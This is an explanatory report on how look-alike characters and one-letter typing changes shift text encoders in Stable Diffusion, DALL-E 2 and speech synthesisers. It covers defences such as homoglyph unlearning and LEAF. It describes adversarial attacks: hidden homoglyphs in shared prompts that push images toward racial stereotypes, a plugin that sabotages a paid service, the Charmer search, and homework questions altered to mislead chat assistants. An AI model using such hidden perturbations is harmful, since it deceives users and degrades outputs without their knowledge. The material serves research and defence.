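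Suppose a picture generated from "A small town" has a similarity of 0.20 with "A small Greek town", and the picture generated from the same prompt with the omicron has 0.26. The increase is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. If a second pair goes from 0.25 to 0.275, its increase is 10%, and the Relative Bias of the two pairs is 20%. This is the average relative increase in similarity, not the share of pictures that look Greek. The same rise of 0.06 from a starting similarity of 0.30 would be an increase of only 20%, so prompts with a low starting similarity have more influence on the average.

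The test conditions favour the effect. Struppek and colleagues inserted the character where an English speaker would put an adjective such as "Greek", and all the prompts concern things that look different in different countries. They added a character instead of replacing one to avoid damaging a word at the same time. That makes the comparison cleaner, but a reader would notice a stray o between two words. Relative Bias therefore measures how strongly a character influences the image, not how strong the effect is when someone hides the character inside "of".

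The measure also depends on which associations OpenCLIP has learned. Struppek and colleagues repeated the test for ọ with the names of ten African countries in place of "African". Most gave a similar result, but "Egyptian", "South African" and "Algerian" gave low values. For "Algerian", they suspect that OpenCLIP never learned to connect the word with pictures that look stereotypically African.

### Results for five characters

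OpenCLIP and CLIP both learned from web captions, so they could share the same stereotypes, which would make OpenCLIP a less independent check on images made with CLIP. Struppek and colleagues therefore added a second measure in the journal article. They gave the same pictures to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, and asked whether, for example, the people had an African appearance or the building was in Greek style. The score is the share of pictures for which BLIP-2 answered yes.

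| Character | People | Buildings | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο | 0.8% → 9.8% | 6.9% → 54.5% | 8.9% → 43.3% |
| Cyrillic о | 0.5% → 1.3% | 0% → 10.5% | 1.9% → 8.9% |
| Arabic ه | 4.7% → 45.4% | 0% → 39.1% | 15.8% → 60.0% |
| Korean ㅇ | 0.8% → 67.7% | 0% → 3.4% | 21.8% → 55.7% |
| ọ (African) | 12.3% → 99.1% | 0.9% → 34.8% | 19.7% → 64.1% |

*Stable Diffusion 1.5: share of pictures in which BLIP-2 recognised the culture, without and with the character*

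Every character raised the share in every group, but by very different amounts. The Greek omicron mostly affected pictures of buildings, which Struppek and colleagues attribute to the strong influence of ancient Greek architecture. The Korean letter changed two thirds of the pictures of people but hardly any of those of buildings. The Cyrillic letter had only a weak effect in every group.

For most prompts without a look-alike character, the share of yes answers from BLIP-2 was close to zero, so the model was not simply answering yes to everything. It is only a partial check on the first measure because it processes images with a CLIP-type encoder. The study reports no human ratings. BLIP-2 classified 99.1% of the pictures of people as showing an African appearance, based on whatever associations with African appearance it had learned from its own training data.

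### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

Struppek and colleagues repeated the measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, and on AltDiffusion-m18, which has the same design and accepts prompts in 18 languages, including Russian, Arabic and Korean.

| Character and subject | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AltDiffusion-m18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο, buildings | 6.9% → 54.5% | 2.5% → 34.8% | 0.8% → 20.5% |
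| Cyrillic о, buildings | 0% → 10.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 5.3% |
| Arabic ه, people | 4.7% → 45.4% | 3.3% → 48.9% | 2.4% → 5.1% |
| Korean ㅇ, people | 0.8% → 67.7% | 1.1% → 78.4% | 0.3% → 24.0% |
| Korean ㅇ, buildings | 0% → 3.4% | 0% → 46.4% | 0.1% → 2.2% |

*Share of pictures in which BLIP-2 recognised the culture, without and with the character*

Measured by Relative Bias, most effects are smaller in version 2.1 than in 1.5. The effects of the Cyrillic о and of ọ almost vanish, while that of the Korean letter grows. BLIP-2's answers show the same changes for the Greek, Cyrillic and Korean characters, but for the Arabic letter they show an effect on people about as strong as in 1.5. For ọ, Relative Bias is close to zero, but the share of buildings in which BLIP-2 recognised the culture rises from 0% to 51.9%. The results for ọ are not comparable between the two versions anyway, because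 the charts label it African for 1.5 and Vietnamese for 2.1.

The results across versions are consistent with the text encoder being responsible. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 share OpenAI's CLIP encoder, and their results are close. The Korean letter raised the share of Korean-looking people to 68.0% in one and 67.7% in the other. Version 2.1 has a different text encoder, and its results differ from theirs, some higher and some lower. That encoder is part of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which is also the model used to compute Relative Bias, so BLIP-2's answers are the safer measure for version 2.1.

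### Locating the effect in the text encoder

An association between Greek letters and Greek buildings could be in the text encoder or in the part of the system that generates the image. Struppek and colleagues looked for it in the encoder in several ways.

They first computed CLIP's embeddings of individual letters and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. Letters from the same script formed clusters. This shows that the encoder distinguishes scripts, but not that it connects them to cultures. Some clustering would be likely even without that connection, because Greek letters whose bytes the tokeniser has not merged start with one of two bytes, CE or CF, so many of them share a token.

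A second experiment changed the embedding directly. They took CLIP's embedding of the Korean ㅇ and subtracted its embedding of the Latin o. They then added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, "A man sitting at a table":

new embedding = E("A man sitting at a table") + E(ㅇ) − E(o)

Stable Diffusion drew Korean-looking men, although the prompt contained no Korean letter. The same procedure worked with the Arabic heh. This is the study's most direct evidence, because the part that draws the image received only numbers from the encoder, and changing those numbers was enough to change the picture. But it covers only selected characters and a handful of pictures, and Struppek and colleagues note in the preprint that the effect was not always strong. They report no control, such as adding the difference between two Latin letters. Without one, a sceptic could argue that large shifts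 in general produce less typical pictures, though it is hard to see why a random shift would produce Korean-looking men.

In early tests of CLIP without a generator, Struppek and colleagues also used wrong captions. They gave several CLIP models twelve real photographs of Athens with the caption "A photo of New York". Replacing letters in the caption with Greek ones markedly increased its similarity to the photographs. The effect was strongest when the Greek letters were inside "New York", but this is harder to interpret because those letters break up the name as well as adding a link to Greece. A caption that names no recognisable place fits Athens better than one that names New York.

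### The association test

The statistical evidence comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues developed in 2017 to find human-like biases in word embeddings. A typical use is to test whether job names are closer to words for men or words for women. Struppek and colleagues replaced the gendered words with letters, and the job names with place names and adjectives.

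The test for Greek uses four sets:

- A: ten Latin letters
- B: ten Greek letters
- X: seven words for the West, such as "USA", "American" and "Berlin"
- Y: seven words for Greece, such as "Greek", "Athens" and "Crete"

For each word w, the test takes the average cosine similarity with the Latin letters and subtracts the average with the Greek letters:

s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

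A positive value means that the word is closer to the Latin letters. The effect size d is the difference between the averages for the two sets of words, divided by the standard deviation of s over all fourteen:

d = [mean over X of s(x, A, B) − mean over Y of s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s

In an invented example, if "Athens" has an average similarity of 0.70 with the Latin letters and 0.74 with the Greek ones, its s is −0.04. If s averages −0.04 for the seven Greek words and +0.02 for the seven Western words, and the standard deviation is 0.033, then d is 0.06 / 0.033, or about 1.8. For two sets of equal size, the maximum d is 2, reached only when all the words within a set have the same s.

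The program tests whether such a difference could be due to chance by dividing the fourteen words into two groups of seven in other ways. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a difference at least as large.

| Letters compared with Latin | CLIP: d | CLIP: p | M-CLIP: d | M-CLIP: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
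| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

CLIP's effect sizes are all significant, and three are close to the maximum. Fourteen words can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways, so the lowest p-value the test can normally give is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic all have this p-value.

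The sets are tiny, and the researchers chose them by hand. Set B for the African letters has only five characters. The p-value accounts for chance in how the words are grouped but not for the choice of letters, so other Greek letters could behave differently. The test also compares Greek letters only with Latin ones, and Greek words only with Western ones, so it can't show whether CLIP links Greek letters to Greece in particular or to foreign places in general. Comparing Greek letters with Cyrillic ones, and words for Greece with words for Russia, would settle this. The generated images already suggest that the link is to a particular place, because the Greek alpha produced Greek flags and the Korean letter produced Korean faces.

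### What the picture generator contributes

The effect sizes do not predict how much the pictures change. Cyrillic has the largest effect size in CLIP, 1.86, but changed Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures the least. The African letters have the smallest effect size, yet one of them, ọ, changed nearly every picture of a person. The comparison is rough, because WEAT uses a whole set of letters while the picture test uses one, and because BLIP-2 may recognise some cultures more easily than others. Even so, a strong association in the encoder is evidently not enough to change the picture strongly.

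The effect also depends on the rest of the system, which has to turn the embedding into an image. Struppek and colleagues attribute the effect to the combination of an encoder that picks up cultural nuances and a diffusion model that can draw a wide variety of images. Differences in the rest of the system could explain why ọ produced Vietnamese-looking images in one generator and African-looking ones in the other, even though both rely on CLIP. Or their encoders may differ, which outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not released DALL-E 2.

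### How rare a letter can be

An early version of the preprint gives caption counts, which the journal article does not include. Struppek and colleagues searched for the characters they had tested, and some related ones, in the 600 million English captions of LAION-Aesthetics V2 5+, the part of LAION-5B on which Stable Diffusion was trained.

| Character | Captions that contain it |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic small а | 989,014 |
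| Greek small omicron | 44,325 |
| Latin ọ | 2,576 |
| Korean ㅇ | 64 |
| Oriya zero | 0 |

The Korean letter appears in about one caption in nine million, yet it has one of the strongest effects on pictures of people. The Oriya zero and the letters of Osmanya, a script for Somali, appear in no captions, and they had no clear cultural effect in Stable Diffusion. Struppek and colleagues conclude that a model can learn an association from very few captions. They add that DALL-E 2's training data must have contained more varied characters, because that model did respond to the Oriya zero.

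The second conclusion is more convincing than the first. The part of Stable Diffusion that draws the picture was trained on these captions, but OpenAI had already trained the text encoder on its own, unpublished captions. If the association is mainly in the encoder, the 64 captions are the wrong ones to count. The count also misses most captions with ordinary Korean words, because these normally contain whole syllables rather than ㅇ as a separate character. An encoder could also learn about ㅇ from other isolated letters that share its first two bytes, E3 85, such as the ㅋ that Koreans type for laughter.

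By these counts, a dataset labelled English contains nearly a million captions with a Cyrillic а. Frequency cannot be the main reason for a strong effect, because Cyrillic letters are far more common than the Korean one and affect the pictures much less. The subjects described in each letter's captions may matter more, but Struppek and colleagues did not count them.

### Multilingual encoders

Unlike CLIP, the multilingual M-CLIP shows no significant association for any of the five groups of letters. Its effect sizes are small, and three of them point in the opposite direction. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training on many languages might reduce the effect of foreign characters.

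That is one possible reason for the difference, but M-CLIP differs from CLIP in other ways. Its text encoder is based on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model with its own tokeniser, and it was trained on translated sentences instead of captions paired with images. Any of these could weaken the link between a letter and a culture. A non-significant result from fourteen words is also weak evidence that no link exists. The value of 0.40 for the African letters, for example, could be chance or a real but modest association. The drop from 1.81 to 0.11 for Greek is too large to dismiss as chance, so M-CLIP is very likely less sensitive than CLIP.

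Struppek and colleagues could not generate images with M-CLIP because its embeddings are incompatible with Stable Diffusion, and training a new generator around it would take too much computing power. They used AltDiffusion-m18 instead, and most effects were much smaller. The Arabic letter made 45.4% of the people look Arab in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 5.1% in AltDiffusion.

The Greek and Korean characters still had clear effects. With the omicron, BLIP-2 recognised a Greek style in 20.5% of the buildings, up from 0.8% without it. AltDiffusion supports Korean, yet the Korean letter raised the share of Korean-looking people from 0.3% to 24.0%, so exposure to a language does not always remove the association with its script. The letter ọ, however, lowered the share of African-looking people from 9.5% to 0.7%. Perhaps AltDiffusion links it to Vietnam, which a question about African appearance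 would not detect.

The comparison with AltDiffusion has the same weakness as the one with M-CLIP, since the whole generator differs from Stable Diffusion. It supports the claim that a multilingual generator can be less sensitive to single characters, but it does not show that the languages are the reason.

### Homoglyph unlearning

Struppek and colleagues also developed homoglyph unlearning, which removes the effect from an existing text encoder. It retrains the encoder to treat a foreign letter like its Latin look-alike and leaves the picture generator unchanged.

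The method starts with two copies of the encoder. One, the teacher E, never changes. The other, the student E′, learns from English captions. For each caption there are two possible tasks. If the caption is unchanged, such as "Two dogs play in the snow", the student should give it the same embedding as the teacher. If the program has replaced an o in the student's copy, as in "A vase οf red flowers" with a Greek omicron, the student should give it the embedding that the teacher gives to the original spelling. The loss adds the two parts:

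L = −[mean over z in B of cos(E(z), E′(z))] − Σ over h of [mean over z′ in Bₕ of cos(E(z′), E′(z′ with h))]

B is a batch of unchanged captions, and Bₕ is a batch in which the letter h replaces one Latin o per caption. With five letters, the lowest possible loss is −6, reached when all the cosines are 1. The student starts out identical to the teacher, so the first part of the loss is already at its minimum. That part is meant to stop the student from changing how it handles ordinary text while it learns the second part.

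Training took 500 steps and about 25 minutes on one graphics processor. Each step used 128 unchanged captions and another 128 for each of the five letters in the table above. Afterwards, most of the cultural effects were gone. With the omicron, the share of buildings that BLIP-2 recognised as Greek fell from 54.5% to 8.3%, compared with 3.7% without any foreign character. With ㅇ, the share of Korean-looking people fell from 67.7% to 0.8%, the same as without it. With ọ, the share of African-looking people fell from 99.1% to 13.9%, compared with 11.6% without it.

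Picture quality hardly changed with the new text encoder, which handles five look-alike characters. Struppek and colleagues measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower score means the two sets are more similar. Over 10,000 prompts, the score rose from 17.05 to 17.22. They also paired the new text encoder with CLIP's image encoder to classify photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell slightly, from 69.82% to 68.66%.

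The test used the same five characters as the training, but inserted them between words instead of replacing letters with them. Greek alpha was not among the five, so the test doesn't show whether the retrained encoder would still turn "Α city in bright sunshine" into a Greek city. Unicode contains thousands of other characters with possible cultural associations, and training on more of them might reduce accuracy further.

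The tests also used English prompts, so they would not have detected harm to people who write in Greek or Russian. Omicron occurs in Ακρόπολη ("Acropolis"), and the Cyrillic о occurs in Москва ("Moscow"). An encoder that has learned to treat both letters as a Latin o may respond less well to these names. Replacing the letters in the input would certainly damage the names, but unlearning might not, because its training examples had a single foreign letter in a Latin caption and the encoder may have learned to treat whole foreign words differently.

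Removing all captions with non-Latin characters before training would be simpler, but Struppek and colleagues advise against it in an early version of the preprint. They warn that a model may respond unpredictably to characters it was not trained on. The model would then have the problem of under-trained tokens instead.

### A fault or a useful feature

It is debatable whether to remove the effect. Struppek and colleagues present it as both a possible feature for users and a weakness that others could exploit.

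The argument for keeping this behaviour is that users can move the pictures towards their own culture by adding one letter from their own script, without rewriting the prompt. Otherwise, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which were trained mostly on English captions, tend to draw a Western and especially an American world, as the flags illustrate. Struppek and colleagues see little potential for harm when the images show food or architecture.

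A look-alike letter can mislead users who do not know it is there. A website that offers ready-made prompts could hide a foreign letter in "A photo of a construction worker" so that all the workers have dark skin, or do the same with "A police mugshot of a man". Struppek and colleagues made such pictures to demonstrate the danger. A user might take the result for the model's normal output. A hidden letter could also remove variety that the plain prompt would have produced. In the preprint, they also describe a commercially motivated attack, in which a browser plugin swaps letters in the names of objects so that a paid service appears not to work.

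How realistic these attacks are depends on what the attacker controls. A plugin that changes the prompt after the user has sent it could just as well add the word "Korean". A look-alike letter gives the attacker an advantage only if the user sees the final text, as with a prompt copied from a website. A warning about unusual characters would help most in that case.

For users, a foreign letter is a poor substitute for naming the culture in the prompt, an option that Struppek and colleagues note in the preprint. "A photo of a Korean actress" is clear to any reader, while the effect of ọ depends on the generator and a Cyrillic А may produce the flag of almost any European country. A letter also tends to replace one stereotype with another. When BLIP-2 classifies 99.1% of the people as looking African, the pictures have a different default but are no more varied.

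A better reason to preserve some sensitivity to scripts is that a person who writes the name of a dish or a festival in its own script usually wants the picture to reflect where it comes from. An encoder that ignored the script would lose that information. This sensitivity becomes a problem when a look-alike letter has the same influence in an English article or preposition. The five-letter version of unlearning can distinguish an intended letter from an accidental or malicious one only by the words around it.

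The effect is also less reliable in long prompts. Struppek and colleagues kept their test prompts short, partly because DALL-E 2 handled complicated ones badly. When they tried a longer description of a portrait, with additions such as "fashion editorial, studio photography, elegant", a single foreign letter had less influence and sometimes no visible effect. Replacing two or three letters partly restored the influence. Explicit details, such as a celebrity's name or a hair colour that conflicts with the stereotype, could also override the letter. They illustrate this with pictures but do not measure it, so it is unclear how long a prompt has to be before one letter stops mattering.

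## Later text encoders and speech synthesis

The image generators that Struppek and colleagues tested used CLIP or a closely related model as their text encoder. Many newer generators use encoders with different tokenisers and training, so the figures for Greek or Korean letters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 do not apply to them.

### Text encoders in newer image generators

| Text encoder | Image generators | A character without its own token becomes | Main risk |
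|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | separate bytes | broken words, associations with the script |
| T5, alongside CLIP | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | an unknown token | the character is lost |
| a general language model | Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 | separate bytes or fragments | fragments that the model cannot combine |
| ByT5, for lettering | systems built on Glyph-ByT5 | separate bytes, as every character does | longer input |

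T5 is a language model that Google released in 2019 and trained on text alone. Google built its tokeniser's vocabulary of about 32,000 entries from English text with some German, French and Romanian. The tokeniser has no entries for Chinese characters and no byte fallback, so 猫 ("cat") and 狗 ("dog") both become the unknown token, and T5's output does not indicate which animal the user asked for. For Greek and Cyrillic, the outcome depends on the letter, because a vocabulary of this kind can include a few common letters of a script and lack the rest.

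If T5 has no entry for a Greek alpha, it receives the city prompt as an unknown token followed by "city in bright sunshine". Nothing in that input suggests Greece, and the missing article hardly matters. But Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also send the prompt to CLIP, whose tokeniser keeps the alpha, so the picture could still look Greek, depending on how much weight the generator gives each encoder.

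Qwen-Image, from Alibaba, takes its text embeddings from Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images. FLUX.2 uses a model from the French company Mistral for this. Qwen's tokeniser is byte-level, so it can encode any text without an unknown token. These models also accept prompts far longer than CLIP's 77 tokens. They can still misread unusual combinations of characters, as the text-only Qwen2.5 did in the experiment by Jang and colleagues.

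Qwen2.5-VL can read words in a photograph, but typed text does not pass through its image encoder, so it may not notice when two typed letters look the same. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the encoder turns a picture into a series of embeddings, which a small network adapts before the language model receives them alongside the embeddings of the text tokens. A Greek alpha in a typed prompt arrives as a token number, as it would in a model without vision.

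Qwen2.5-VL could have learned to link scripts with pictures during training. Its developers first trained the image encoder on a matching task like CLIP's, then trained all the parts together on questions about images. T5 was trained only on text. It could have learned that Greek letters and Greek subjects go together, but the image generator would have had to learn what to draw in response.

ByT5 is a version of T5 that reads bytes instead of word pieces. *Glyph-ByT5* (2024) adapts it for lettering, such as the words on a shop sign. The argument for a separate encoder is that CLIP learned to capture what a picture shows, which takes little knowledge of spelling. A byte-level encoder receives the exact spelling, and *Glyph-ByT5* also learned to match text with pictures of that text. It would therefore distinguish a Greek alpha from a Latin A even where the two should look the same on the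 sign.

Developers of new generators often test lettering. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) compares English and Chinese lettering from several models, and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) extends the comparison to more languages. Both rely on selected pictures, and in both the developers judge their own model the best. Good Chinese lettering is evidence that characters such as 猫 reach the generator intact, but not that the generator handles homoglyphs correctly. A generator could letter a Greek sign perfectly and still draw a Greek city when a Greek alpha replaces the article "A" in an English prompt.

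### Why one changed character moves CLIP's embedding

CLIP remains in wide use, and researchers are still trying to make it less sensitive to small changes in spelling. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity in *Robustness in Both Domains*, using captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs with English descriptions. For each caption, they searched for the single-character change that moved the embedding furthest. In the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cosine similarity between the original and altered captions averaged 0.56 after one change and 0.33 after two.

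Much of this happens because CLIP's tokeniser separates letters from digits and symbols before merging, so a digit or symbol inside a word always splits it. "Stands" with a 3 in place of the d becomes "stan", "3" and "s". A wrong letter can also prevent the usual merges, as in "griezly" for "grizzly", and a letter in place of a space joins two words, as in "onoskis" for "on skis". The encoder then receives tokens that rarely or never accompanied the right picture in training.

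With two such typing errors, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a footballer when the caption described a bear, and a lizard when it described a woman on skis. A human reader would still have understood either caption.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, found that putting a spelling corrector in front of a model protects it from such attacks only under narrow assumptions. Some correctors, for example, assume that nobody adds or removes a space. The study introduced Charmer, a program that searches for harmful changes to a text. Attacks on a text classifier with a corrector succeeded in 0.96% of cases when they obeyed all the assumptions, but dropping one assumption could raise the rate to 98.09%.

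### Training the encoder on the worst change

The method in *Robustness in Both Domains*, called LEAF, retrains the encoder so that a caption with a typing error gets nearly the same embedding as the correct caption. As in homoglyph unlearning, a student E′ starts as a copy of a fixed teacher E. But LEAF does not use a list of letters chosen in advance. It searches for the change that currently does the most damage to each caption:

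loss = average over captions S of [max over S′ of ‖E(S) − E′(S′)‖²]

S′ stands for any permitted variant of S within a chosen edit distance. The edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. "Hello" and "Hallo" have a distance of 1, while "Hello" and "Haloo" have a distance of 2. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with a distance of 1.

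Even at that distance there are too many variants to try them all. "A city in bright sunshine" has 25 characters and 26 places to insert another, which makes 51 positions. With an alphabet of 100 characters, this gives about 5,000 possible changes for one short caption. LEAF reduces the search to two steps:

1. Pick 50 random positions, try a space in each, and keep the position where the embedding moves furthest from the teacher's.
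2. Try 50 random characters in that position, and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

The student then learns from the resulting caption. The program evaluates about 100 variants per caption, regardless of length, and can process a whole batch at once. In a trial on a small CLIP model, attacking a batch of 128 captions took 3.2 seconds with LEAF and 118 seconds with the standard version of Charmer. After training, accuracy on altered text was 59.8% for the model trained with LEAF and 60.2% for the one trained with Charmer.

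A further rule prevents changes that create new English words. Without it, the search turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". A generator that draws a beer in response to "beer" is working correctly, so a student that learns to treat the two words alike loses a real distinction. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained without the rule, the model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, compared with a fall to 72.6% with the rule.

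The student was trained on a small set of 80,000 captions, repeated 30 times. The tokeniser apparently stayed the same, since the instructions on the model page are to load OpenAI's original program for preparing the text. "Stan3s" still enters the encoder as three pieces, but the student has learned to give those pieces an embedding close to that of "stands". Training can therefore compensate for some of the damage a tokeniser does.

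### Results for news, search and images

The first test used AG-News, a collection of news items on four subjects. The researchers gave CLIP one picture for each subject and had it assign each item to the picture with the most similar embedding. They then ran Charmer on every item and counted an item as correct under attack only if CLIP still chose the right picture after the worst one-character change Charmer found.

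| Image encoder | Text encoder | Correct, original text | Correct, one character changed | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 74.4% | 44.7% | 76.4% |
| retrained | original | 78.7% | 44.5% | 74.7% |
| original | LEAF | 73.9% | 60.1% | 73.4% |
| retrained | LEAF | 78.0% | 63.2% | 72.6% |

*Results for CLIP ViT-L/14. The retrained image encoder comes from earlier work on small changes to images.*

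The study's introduction gives the improvement as 44.5% to 63.3%, which compares the two models with a retrained image encoder. With OpenAI's original image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 44.7% to 60.1%, but accuracy on ImageNet, whose class names contained no typing errors, fell by three percentage points.

Much of the benefit comes from simply including typing errors in the training captions. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the search with one random change per caption, accuracy under attack rose by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points with the search. A developer with little computing power could get about half the improvement by adding random errors to the captions.

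LEAF also makes image search with CLIP more resistant to altered queries. In this test, Charmer changed the search text to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated sentence. With two characters changed, the original ViT-L/14 ranked the right picture first for 30.7% of queries, and the retrained model did so for 40.2%. The two were nearly equal on unaltered queries, at 49.1% and 48.7%. For the larger ViT-g/14, retraining raised accuracy under attack from 37.5% to 48.7% but lowered accuracy on unaltered queries from 60.6% to 56.0%.

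For image generation, the researchers replaced the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger generator with two CLIP-type encoders, and left the image-generating part unchanged. They then used CLIPScore to measure how well each picture matched the original, correctly spelled caption. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity of caption and picture multiplied by 100, which they computed with a different CLIP model.

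| Changed characters | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

*Average match between picture and original caption on MS-COCO*

LEAF barely improves Stable Diffusion 1.5's results when a single character is changed, although it raises the average similarity of the embeddings from 0.56 to 0.87. This is probably because LEAF trains a single embedding for the whole caption, while Stable Diffusion also uses the encoder's output for the individual tokens. The training objective does not directly keep those outputs stable. The gain is clearer with two or more changes, and larger in SDXL. Even in SDXL, two changed characters lower the LEAF version's score by 4.7 points, compared with 7.3 for the original.

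These results are for the worst changes a search program could find, which is a harder test than ordinary typing. CLIPScore also relies on a CLIP model that has its own weaknesses, although that model receives the caption without errors.

### Whether LEAF covers homoglyphs

Replacing a Latin A with a Greek alpha has an edit distance of 1, so it would be a valid change for LEAF if the alphabet contained Greek letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not list their alphabet. The altered captions they print, with words such as "@ookcase" and "woma6n", contain only basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Their results are therefore evidence about how the retrained encoder responds to typing errors and inserted symbols, but not about how it responds to a Greek or Cyrillic letter.

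LEAF may partly help, because it trains the encoder to recover a word from what remains of it, and a Cyrillic letter in an object's name breaks the word into unfamiliar pieces much as a digit does. A retrained encoder might recognise "Ben" with a Cyrillic В more often, so that Big Ben appears in the rainy picture again.

The Greek city is a different case, because the alpha leaves every important word intact and adds an association with Greece. LEAF's training examples do not contain such an association, so the student was not trained to unlearn it. Adding Greek and Cyrillic letters to the alphabet would be easy, and the search would then find the most harmful ones automatically. As with homoglyph unlearning, the developer would also have to test prompts in Greek and Russian.

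### A speech synthesiser that knows 75 characters

In the image experiments, a foreign letter can both damage a word and introduce an association. The damage is easier to study alone in speech synthesis. *Pixel-TTS* (Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues, 2026) compared two synthesisers that differ mainly in how they process text. Both were trained on LibriTTS, 585 hours of English speech from audiobooks.

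The conventional version has an embedding for each of the 75 characters in LibriTTS. It replaces any other character with the blank symbol it uses to pad a text to the length of the recording. If someone writes "cat" with a Cyrillic а, the synthesiser receives c, a blank and t. It would receive the same input for "cut" with an unknown letter in place of the u.

The other version, Pixel-TTS, draws each character as a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image. A single network layer turns the 256 pixel values into a 512-number embedding, and the rest of the system works as in the conventional version. When the font draws the Cyrillic and Latin letters identically, they get the same embedding.

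Arigala and colleagues replaced letters in English sentences with look-alikes, at rates from one letter in ten up to every letter. They measured the word error rate, which compares a transcript of the synthetic speech with the original sentence:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the original

The rate can exceed 100%. If a sentence has ten words and the transcript has three of them wrong, one missing and eight added, the rate is 12/10, or 120%.

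| Change to the text | Conventional | Pixel-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% | 2.28% |
| Homoglyphs, replacement rate 0.1 | 26.67% | 5.00% |
| Homoglyphs, replacement rate 1.0 | 119.55% | 34.88% |
| Digits for letters ("th3"), replacement rate 0.1 | 15.35% | 9.87% |
| Digits for letters, replacement rate 1.0 | 101.15% | 77.18% |

*Word error rates of the two synthesisers*

At a replacement rate of 0.1, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one foreign letter if all its letters have look-alikes. The conventional synthesiser got only 27% of the words wrong, so it probably pronounced some of the altered words correctly using their remaining letters. At a rate of 1.0, few of the original letters remained.

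This synthesiser cannot have linked Greek letters to Greece, because it has no embedding for them and its training data contained neither pictures nor web captions. The encoding alone was enough to lose the words. Like the older policy of unknown tokens, it removes their meaning without replacing it with a different one.

The resulting speech may still sound fluent. Arigala and colleagues also used UTMOS, a program that estimates how natural speech sounds on a scale up to 5. With every replaceable letter swapped, the conventional synthesiser still scored 3.21, compared with about 4.1 for real recordings. A listener without the text could mistake fluent but wrong words for the intended message.

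Pixel-TTS relies on the shapes of characters instead of their code points. It does less well when digits replace letters, presumably because a 3 only loosely resembles an e. Its error rate of 34.88% for homoglyphs shows that some of those substitutes also looked different enough to cause errors.

For an English synthesiser, a simpler fix may be to replace any letter outside the 75 known characters with its Latin look-alike before synthesis. The same replacement would damage Russian prompts in an image generator, but this synthesiser cannot process Russian anyway. Arigala and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unclear how much of Pixel-TTS's advantage would remain against it.

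### Where reading the shape helps less

Shape is a poor guide to pronunciation in another language. Arigala and colleagues gave both synthesisers German, French and Dutch texts without further training. Pixel-TTS was better in all three languages, but both versions made many errors:

| Language | Characters outside the 75 | Conventional | Pixel-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.45% | 71.49% | 66.48% |
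| French | 0.82% | 63.95% | 62.56% |
| Dutch | 0.07% | 47.14% | 44.30% |

*Share of unknown characters in the text, and word error rates*

Pixel-TTS's handling of unknown characters, to which Arigala and colleagues attribute the improvement, cannot be the main reason for it in Dutch, where only 360 characters were unknown. Even if each of them spoiled a different word, they would affect roughly 0.4% of the words, while the error rate fell by almost three percentage points. Most of the remaining errors probably come from reading foreign words with English pronunciation.

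The advantage was larger after further training on ten hours of German. The conventional version needed 23 new embeddings for characters such as umlauts and digits, and its final error rate was 17.22%, compared with 9.85% for Pixel-TTS. Early in this training, the conventional version's error rate rose from 71% to 125%. The new characters made up only 1.4% of the German text, so the way the researchers added them, or some other part of the setup, may have put the conventional version at a disadvantage.

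In a separate experiment, larger versions of both models were trained on English, German, French and Dutch together. The average cosine similarity between the embedding of a plain vowel such as "a" and those of its accented forms was about zero in the conventional model and 0.989 in Pixel-TTS. Pixel-TTS also had the lower error rate in French, at 12.14% compared with 14.26%, so the high similarity did not seem to make e and é hard to tell apart. All the languages in the study use the Latin script, so it provides no evidence about Arabic or Ethiopic.

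### What chat assistants recognise and miss

A large language model can sometimes work out an unfamiliar character from the words around it. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, where they aimed to alter homework questions so that students could still read them but would get wrong answers from a chat assistant.

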